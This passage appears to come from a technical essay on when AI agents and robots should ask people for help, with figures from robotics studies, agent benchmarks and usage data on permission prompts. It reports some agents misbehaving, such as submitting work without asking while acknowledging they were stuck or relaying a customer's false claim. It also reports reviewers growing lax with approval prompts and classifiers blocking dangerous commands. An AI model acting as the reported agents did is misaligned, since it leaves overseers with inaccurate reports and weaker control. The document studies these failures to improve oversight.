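The effort of a correct repair doesn't affect the decision, because the robot has to make that repair in any case. The decision depends on the burden of the question relative to the damage from a wrong repair. If a wrong repair adds only 4, as with a calendar entry that is easy to delete, a question with a burden of 3 is worth asking only when the robot's chance of choosing the right repair is below 6%. If it adds 100, as a wrong payment might, the threshold rises to 91%. It never goes above 94%, however large the damage, because the person is sometimes wrong too.

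That upper limit applies only when the person is there to supply information, not when the question is one of authority or preference. The couple who disagree about the delivery address have to make the decision themselves, and an agent would have no right to make it for them even if it could predict their choice 99% of the time.

Pathak and Krishna also include a third option, which is to consult another of the robot's own sensors at a cost of 0.5. One of their models, Qwen2.5-VL, diagnosed about 32% of failed grasps correctly from camera images, and 51% when it also received a text summary of the robot's force data. The expected costs are:

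| Price of a question | Act | Read the force data, then act | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 3, the robot should ask, and if it is 6, the robot should read the force data. Specialised software that diagnosed 99% of these failures from the same data would reduce the overall penalty for using the data to about 1.6. Asking this person would have a higher overall penalty even if the question itself added nothing, because the person gives an unhelpful or wrong reply one time in five. In the shop, a log of who last changed the order could be just as informative as the force data, and a harness that can read the log should do so before it interrupts the customer.

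### How six models used the choice

Pathak and Krishna tested whether models choose this way. In a simulator, a robot arm tried to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The software caused each failure by design, so the true cause was known. In grasp failures, the object slipped because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or its surface was slippery. In detection failures, the robot could not find the object, for instance because something hid it or the light was dim.

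Before testing the models, they trained small classifiers to measure how much each sensor reveals about a failure. A classifier using force data identified the cause of a grasp failure with an accuracy of 0.99, while the best image classifier reached 0.55. For detection failures, a classifier reached 0.91 from images alone. The contrast is partly due to the simulator, which never renders weight or friction, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. For a third kind of failure, in which the robot could not put the object down, the image classifier scored 0.998. Its score fell to 0.605 from new camera angles because it had learned where the container appeared in the picture.

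Pathak and Krishna then gave six open vision-language models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, eight images from each failed attempt and asked them to choose a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined". Three of the models chose that option most of the time. When the researchers moved it from the end of the list to the beginning, Qwen's rate of choosing it for grasp failures fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%, and Qwen instead chose the second option in 33 of 35 cases. Two Nvidia models, Cosmos-Reason2 and Cosmos3-Nano, kept choosing "cannot be determined" for grasp failures wherever it appeared in the list. This was the right answer, because those images hold little evidence, but Cosmos3-Nano also chose it for most of the detection failures, where the images do show the cause.

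None of the models identified the causes of grasp failures from images better than always guessing the most common cause, which is right 40% of the time. According to the paper's summary, the same is true of detection failures, but in its results table two models scored 39% and 42% when they had to choose a cause, compared with 31% for guessing. With about 35 test cases of each kind, those differences are too small to mean much. The models' stated confidence did not help either. Qwen gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

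In the decision test, each model could act or ask one question. A model that is right about 32% of the time would do better on average by asking when the penalty for asking is 1 or 3, and by acting when it is 6 or 10. None of the six models followed this pattern. Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, whatever the penalty. InternVL3 asked in 77% to 97% of cases, and Llama in only 19% to 29%, even when the penalty was low. The ask rate of Cosmos-Reason2 ranged from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of the prompt, but did not vary with the penalty. It asked least when the prompt instructed it to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold, because its confidence in being right was always very high.

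A single answer still made a large difference. The four models for which Pathak and Krishna report this result reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.81 when they asked a simulated person, close to that person's own 0.80. But the simulated person was a script that was given the true cause and returned a correct, vague or wrong reply at random, regardless of how the question was worded. Its correct replies also used wording close to that in the model's list of causes.

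When the scripted reply gave the same information indirectly, such as by saying that the object kept sliding out of the robot's fingers, Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and Cosmos3-Nano's from 0.77 to 0.48. The other two models' accuracy fell much less. If the penalty for asking is 3, an accuracy of 0.54 after the question gives an expected total penalty of 3 + 1 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.6. A robot that is right 32% of the time without asking has a lower expected penalty, 7.8, if it acts at once. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on whether the agent can understand a normal reply.

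Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should rest on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. A team can measure accuracy before deployment by staging failures of each type and counting how often the model names the right cause. They used 25 staged failures per type, which can be enough. If a model gets 8 of 25 right, its true accuracy probably lies between 17% and 52% (a 95% interval). At a price of 3, the robot should ask, because that whole range is below the 59% threshold. At a price of 6, the threshold is 24%, which is inside the range, so the team would need to stage more failures. The team would also have to measure accuracy again whenever the model or its environment changes.

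The same method could work for software agents, because a team can easily simulate a locked order or a revoked permission. The results may not carry over, though, because these six models are small, and frontier models may well be better at diagnosing failures and judging whether a question is worth asking.

### Robots that asked for a specific action

The person also has to understand the request, which Pathak and Krishna did not test because their helper was scripted. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct precedent. Its robots assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when a step failed. Knepper and colleagues described the same approach in a 2015 journal article, *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help*.

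Assembling the table took 48 steps, each with preconditions and postconditions in the style of STRIPS. Motion-capture cameras tracked every part, robot and person, so the software could test whether a robot was holding a leg, for example. Without failures, the assembly took about ten minutes, but in the experiments something failed roughly every two minutes. The robots then paused while the software used a model of possible human actions, which the team had written in advance, to work out what a person could do to make the failed condition true. The software then put that action into words.

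Suppose a robot needs the white leg that is lying on the black table, and there is another white leg on the floor. "Give me the white leg" describes the right action, but it describes a wrong one equally well. The software therefore built candidate sentences from a small grammar and used a model of language understanding to estimate how well each sentence fitted every action the person might take. It chose the sentence with the highest score:

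score = fit with the intended action / sum of the fits with all possible actions

The score is the estimated probability that a listener will do what the robot needs. With invented numbers, if the short sentence fits each of the two legs at 0.9, its score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. Adding "that is on the black table" might lower the fit with the right leg to 0.8 and with the wrong one to 0.1, which raises the score to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. Without the division, the software would choose the shorter, ambiguous sentence, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

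Tellex and colleagues first tested the requests online. People saw a picture of the scene, read a request and picked which of five videos showed what they would do in response. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| How the request was composed | Example | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me" | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit with the intended action | "Give me the white leg" | 52% |
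| Highest score with a model of the listener | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | A sentence naming the leg, where it is and where to put it | 94% |

People who were told only "Help me" did no better than guessing. Modelling the listener helped, but people still misunderstood about a third of those requests, often because they confused "near the table" with "under the table". Better wording could have raised comprehension from 64% to 94%. A current language model could probably achieve much of that gain if it had accurate information about the scene.

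In the second test, 16 people each spent 15 minutes on their own assembly task while the robots worked nearby. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard requests written with the model of the listener.

| | "Please help me" | Specific request | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without errors | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Problem solved within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80.0% | 0.174 |
| Time needed, excluding handing over parts | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

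Only the reduction in errors is statistically significant. People in both groups could try several actions within the minute, which may explain why the vague request often succeeded. The study also compared the specific requests only with the weakest alternative, so it doesn't show that they work better than a template. One participant who had heard only the vague request wrote that the robots could not communicate their actual problem, and that it was unclear which robot had it.

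Of the robots' 102 requests, 26 went unmet within the time limit. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot that takes the chance of a refusal into account beforehand. It estimates the cost of leaving a step to the person as:

cost = weight of human effort × time needed / probability that the person agrees

If a step takes a person 30 seconds, human time counts double, and the person agrees half the time, the threshold for asking is 2 × 30 / 0.5 = 120 seconds. The robot should attempt the step itself if it expects to need less time than that. In trials with 18 people, the robot and its partner completed 78% of tasks, compared with 28% when a language model divided the work without estimates of what the robot could do. The people also did more of the steps (40% instead of 18%). The formula suggests that a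 software agent should use a higher threshold for a person who seldom answers.

### What to put in the request

A robot that needs a table leg can name the one action that would help. A software agent more often needs a decision, and the person may not have looked at the task for hours. In the case of the delivery address, the agent might write:

> Order 5182 should go to 14 Mill Lane, but at 14:05 it still showed 3 Park Road, with the status "packed". I sent the change once, at 14:01. The warehouse can hold the parcel until 16:00. After that it leaves for Park Road. Should I hold it and correct the address, which delays delivery by a day, let it go to Park Road, or do something else? If I hear nothing by 15:45, I will hold it.

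The message begins with the expected and the observed state, because the person may see that one of them is wrong. For example, the customer may now want the parcel at Park Road after all, in which case the check has raised a false alarm. In the trials by Yu and colleagues, the robot asked someone to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and the person replied that there were no scissors there. The robot then fetched the scissors. The person could correct the mistake because the request included the scissors' supposed location. The message should also include the time of the reading, since the order may change before the customer sees the message.

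The agent should tell the person what it has already tried, because they may otherwise repeat it. If the agent has sent a payment and doesn't know whether it went through, someone told only that the invoice is unpaid may pay it by hand, and the company could pay twice. The agent should therefore make clear whether an attempt failed or its outcome is unknown.

If the agent says what can still be reversed, and for how long, the person can judge how urgent the question is and what harm a wrong answer would do. These facts may also change what the agent does before asking. Pathak and Krishna point out that a robot holding an unstable object may have to put it somewhere safe before starting a conversation. Likewise, if the 16:00 deadline were only minutes away, the agent would do better to hold the parcel first and then ask, provided it has permission to hold it.

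The options offered to the person have to be actions the agent can carry out. Fixed options also make the reply easier to interpret, which matters if an agent understands paraphrases as badly as Qwen did. But options can mislead if the agent has misunderstood the problem. Every question that Pathak and Krishna recorded from their two main models sought to confirm or rule out a particular cause, even after the model had reported that the cause could not be determined. A real person who is asked whether the object was too slippery may truthfully say no, and the robot still won't know what went wrong. An agent without a good diagnosis should say so and ask an open question, and even a good list of options should allow a different answer.

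The person may not answer. The furniture robots waited 60 seconds, then moved on to another part of the assembly. A software agent needs a similar rule, and the safest default is usually the option that is easiest to reverse, which here means holding the parcel.

The harness should fill in the facts from its own readings and its log of tool calls, and leave the agent to explain the options. Otherwise the request for help can repeat the agent's mistakes, as in the handover described earlier, where an agent passed on a customer's false claim to be a Gold member. If the harness keeps a record of evidence and attempts, as *RegenHarness* does, it already has most of what the message needs when the budget runs out.

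No study cited here has tested this format on people who supervise software agents. The robot experiments support making the message specific, but the rest of the design follows from the kinds of failure the message has to prevent.

### Reading the state again after the person has acted

After a furniture robot asked for help, its software kept testing the failed condition until it became true or a minute had passed. If it became true, the robot said thank you and went back to work. It didn't matter what the person said or did, as long as the leg ended up where the robot needed it.

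A software agent has the same reason to check after a person helps, because people make mistakes and can misjudge what their own actions did. A warehouse employee who changes the address by hand may get the same misleading success message the agent did. If the employee replies "Done", the harness still has to check whether the address changed. In the furniture study, more than a fifth of the interventions involved an error even when the requests were specific.

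*Sentry* (2026), a system for repairing agents' failures while they work, instructs a model to judge whether each repair removed the exact failure that triggered it, not just whether the task seems to be going well. That is a sensible first test, but a repair can break something else. The employee might correct the address and accidentally remove an item from the order. The published procedure for the furniture robots tests a step's conditions in sequence without returning to earlier ones, so it could miss this kind of damage until a later step depended on whatever was broken. After a person intervenes, the harness should rerun the whole check, including the frame condition.

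The expected state may also have changed. If the customer decides to let the parcel go to Park Road, the original postcondition will never become true, and a harness that keeps testing it will trigger the same question again. The harness has to replace the old address in the postcondition with the customer's choice before it reads the order again. It also has to give the agent the new result, because the agent's conversation still contains the old one.

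If the check fails again, the agent's next request should include what the person did and what the order shows now, so that the person can try something different or pass the problem to somebody with more access. If the agent just resends its first message, the person may think nobody read their reply.

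## How often people are asked, and how often for nothing

Even a well-written request for help interrupts someone. The number of requests a person gets depends on how often the agent's steps fail, how often the checks are wrong, and how many steps a task takes. A check that is rarely wrong can still cause many interruptions over a long task.

### From one check to a whole run

Let f be the probability that a step fails, s the probability that the check detects a failed step, and a the probability that the check rejects a correct one. A check fails either because it detects a real failure or because it raises a false alarm, so the probability of a failed check at any one step is:

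p = fs + (1 − f)a

If the steps are independent, a run of n steps has no failed check with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If every failed check leads to a question, the probability of at least one interruption is:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − fs − (1 − f)a)ⁿ

Suppose an agent fails at 2% of steps, the check detects 80% of the failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a run has 20 steps. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts interact:

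p = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.016 + 0.0098 = 0.0258

P(interruption) = 1 − 0.9742²⁰ ≈ 0.41

The agent would interrupt someone in about 41% of runs, although each check raises an alarm less than 3% of the time. Of these alarms, 62% are real (0.016 / 0.0258). The check also misses a failure at 0.4% of steps, so about 8% of runs contain a missed failure, assuming work continues after each question. In 1,000 runs there would be 320 real alarms, 196 false ones and 80 missed failures.

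Changing one or two of the numbers has very different effects on the quantity and the quality of the questions:

| Change to the example | Runs with an interruption | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 62% |
| A second read cuts false alarms to 0.1% | 29% | 94% |
| The harness repairs half of the detected failures without asking | 30% | 45% |
| The agent fails at only 0.2% of steps | 21% | 14% |
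| The agent fails at only 0.2% of steps, and a second read cuts false alarms to 0.1% | 5% | 62% |

The second read and the automatic repairs reduce interruptions by about the same amount. But the repairs remove only real alarms, so more than half of the remaining questions are unnecessary. Similarly, a team that upgrades its model and keeps its old checks will get fewer questions, but about six in seven of them will be unnecessary.

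The formula assumes that a failure or false alarm at one step doesn't change the chances of one at the next, which is often untrue in real runs. If an agent fails to create a folder, every move into that folder will fail too. A postcondition with the wrong field name will keep rejecting correct results. Alarms then come in bursts, so the same number of alarms affects fewer runs. For example, if the 196 false alarms came in bursts of four, they would fall on about 49 runs. A missed failure can also make later steps more likely to fail.

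Few studies report both s and a, but Dip and colleagues do. Their model judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs (s) and 13.9% of fault-free runs (a). If one run in ten were faulty, that judge would flag about 21% of runs, and 60% of its flags would be false. They also tested checks learned from earlier responses, which flagged 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the fault-free ones. On the counting tasks, a person who investigated every flag would have found fewer faulty runs than one who picked the same number of runs at random.

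### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms occur because the check reads out-of-date data. A check that relied on the slow ticket search in Li's tests would raise a false alarm after every new ticket, so a check with an average false-alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong every time at one particular step. Reading again helps once the delay has passed.

Other people's legitimate changes can also cause false alarms when a check compares the state before and after an action. If such changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ, the probability that at least one falls within a period t is:

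P(somebody else's change) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose colleagues change a shared calendar six times an hour on average. Comparing the calendar before and after a five-second action would pick up someone else's change 0.8% of the time, while comparing it before and after a ten-minute task would do so 63% of the time. Comparing over shorter periods or narrowing the frame condition would help. Reading the calendar a second time would not, because the colleague's change would still be there.

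The third cause is a predicate that rejects valid alternatives. If a user says that Room 4 or Room 5 would do, a predicate that requires Room 4 will reject a booking for Room 5. Reading the calendar again gives the same result, so these false alarms continue until somebody corrects the predicate.

### Tests that reject correct work

Coding benchmarks offer the best evidence on this third cause, because they use tests written for one solution to judge many others. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. The model gets the problem description and has to write a fix that passes the tests without seeing them.

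OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to the post's summary. Its detailed account attributes the flaws to the tests, the problem descriptions or both:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
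|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests demand functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would crash the tests before they checked its behaviour. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

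The 59.4% overstates how common flaws are across all 500 problems. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed them in at least some of 64 attempts, and flawed tests are more common among problems that models fail. But even if the other 362 had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. Three experts had reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove such flaws, so careful human review doesn't reliably prevent them.

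OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. On one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced a memorized parameter name that the tests required but the problem description didn't include. Such memorization makes strict tests look fairer than they are. An agent working on a company's own records has no published solution to draw on.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks have the opposite fault of letting incomplete work pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint. Excluding tasks with this fault, both reviews found that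 roughly a quarter of the benchmark has tests or instructions that could cause correct work to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%.

These figures count flawed tasks, not false alarms, since solutions that happen to match a strict test still pass. A check on an invoice amount also has far fewer valid alternatives to allow for than a test of new code. False alarms are more likely when a postcondition covers free text or when the user would accept several outcomes. In those cases a false alarm has some value, because the harness can use the person's answer to correct the predicate.

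### How often agents ask

The studies cited here measure how often agents ask a person for help, or hand over to one, for reasons such as missing information. None measures how often agents ask because a state check failed.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured information in 300 coding and database tasks, leaving an average of 3.8 gaps per task. Some gaps were missing values, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop, and others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. The agent could ask questions of a simulated person, played by a language model. The model gave the missing information if a question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The trigger for asking was the agent noticing that it didn't know something.

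| Model | Tasks | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 14% | 55% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 24% | 57% | 67% | 2% |
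| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 27% | 52% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 36% | 48% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 35% | 26% | 69% | 9% |

A task counts as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. If each relevant question resolved one gap, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task and Claude Opus 4.6 about four. Nearly half of each model's questions were irrelevant, so asking less often did not make the questions more relevant.

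Claude also needed access to the environment to ask good questions. On the database tasks, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description. But in 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted its work without asking.

These models date from early 2026, and training can change how they behave. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. It then resolved more gaps, asked more relevant questions and passed more tasks. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when models hand a decision to a person, also found large differences between models, even within one family, and no link to model size. Training a model to reason about its uncertainty and how bad a mistake would be brought its choices close to optimal.

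Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI asks for help when it judges that it is stuck or that the task is unclear. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested the agent with simulated users on 162 research tasks. When the user had extra information about the task, the agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those. When the user was a stronger model without that information, it asked in 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each. The share of correct answers was 30.3% without a user, 51.9% with the informed user, and 42.6% with the stronger model. The questions account for only part of this gain, because the simulated user also commented on the plan and supplied an answer whenever the agent had none. The informed user supplied an answer in 18% of tasks.

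Evidence from actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed sessions of Claude Code. Claude itself classified the reasons why it had stopped, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
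| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The post's list of reasons Claude stopped has no category for a failed state check. Some stops to gather test results may have followed a failed check, but the post doesn't count those separately. Claude stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

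In customer service, the closest figure to a handover rate comes from Advani's benchmark, where 753 of 9,876 runs (7.6%) were honest failures, a category that includes transfers to a human. Agents made these transfers based on their own judgement or company policy. The figure doesn't separate transfers from other honest failures, and it leaves out transfers in successful runs. None of the studies cited here gives a handover rate for a live customer service system.

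*Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, by Shivam, relays a September 2026 Reuters report about Meta's personal agent Muse, which calls businesses to make appointments or get quotes. In a test with half of its employees, Meta let Muse pass calls it could not complete to human contractors. One insurance company, for instance, kept hanging up when it recognised an automated caller. According to an internal post, the human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, but the report doesn't give the share of calls they took over. Employees also worried about sensitive information reaching the contractors, a risk that doesn't arise when an agent asks its own user.

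In 2019, people took part in about 36% of the calls made by Google's booking service Duplex. They began about a quarter of all calls and had to intervene in 15% of those that the software began.

Two results give a rough idea of how often state checks might lead to questions. In one of the benchmarks in *Magentic-UI*, a web page displays a password only when the task is complete, so the agent can tell whether it has finished. The agent made a new plan in 52.9% of these tasks, close to its failure rate of 54.5%. In normal use it asks the user to approve each new plan, so it would have asked about roughly half of the tasks. SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks when a quarter of them were faulty. If it had asked a person about the rest, it would have asked about a third of the tasks.

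### What frequent alarms do to attention

People may stop reading alarms carefully if most are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on a related kind of request, the prompts that ask users to approve a command before it runs. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

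Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study was large and measured behavior rather than stated intentions, and the testers were not told its purpose. But they worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Those who had seen more prompts may also have worked faster or differed in other ways, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic published the results in support of its own product, an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

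Data from real projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

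Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which probably concern safe commands. In the example above, 62% of the alarms from failed state checks are real, so people have more reason to take them seriously, but no study cited here has tested whether they do. The content of the message may matter too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. An alarm from a state check can show that effect.

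If people start to ignore alarms, the check loses much of its value. In the example, if they dismiss half of the real alarms, the share of runs with an uncorrected failure rises from 8% to about 21%.

Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

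### Fewer and better questions

A second read is the simplest remedy for alarms that clear up by themselves. In the example, it removes about 176 of the 196 false alarms per 1,000 runs, assuming that nine in ten come from delays or other temporary causes. If most came from faulty predicates, a second read would remove few of them, and the team would do better to record which checks people dismiss and correct those.

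Grouping alarms can also reduce interruptions. In the example, 1,000 runs produce 516 alarms, spread over about 407 runs. Sending one message per run instead of one per alarm would cut interruptions by about a fifth, and 68% of the messages would contain at least one real problem. The reduction would be larger if alarms came in bursts. Two of the twelve participants in a user study of Magentic-UI said they would rather answer several questions at once. But the harness can't delay an alarm if later steps depend on the answer, as the file moves depended on the new folder in the Gemini incident.

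When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The company Gusto reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. A similar rule for state checks could let the agent handle isolated, harmless failures and involve a person after repeated ones.

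Designers can also have the agent ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Plan approval can replace approvals before each action but not checks afterwards, because it doesn't show whether the steps worked.

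The last option is to check only consequential steps. Six of the twelve Magentic-UI participants thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need their approval, while several wanted to approve payments and emails. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. Suppose that 4 of the 20 steps in the example are hard to reverse:

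| | Runs with an interruption | Runs with an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 20 steps and ask about every alarm | 41% | 8% |
| Check only the 4 consequential steps | 10% | 29% |
| Check all 20 steps but ask only about the 4 | 10% | 8% |

Checking fewer steps saves the person's attention but leaves many more failures undetected. Since reads usually take few resources, the harness can check every step and consider the burden on the person only in deciding when to ask. For the failed checks at the other 16 steps, it would have to let the agent attempt a safe repair and list anything unresolved in a final summary.
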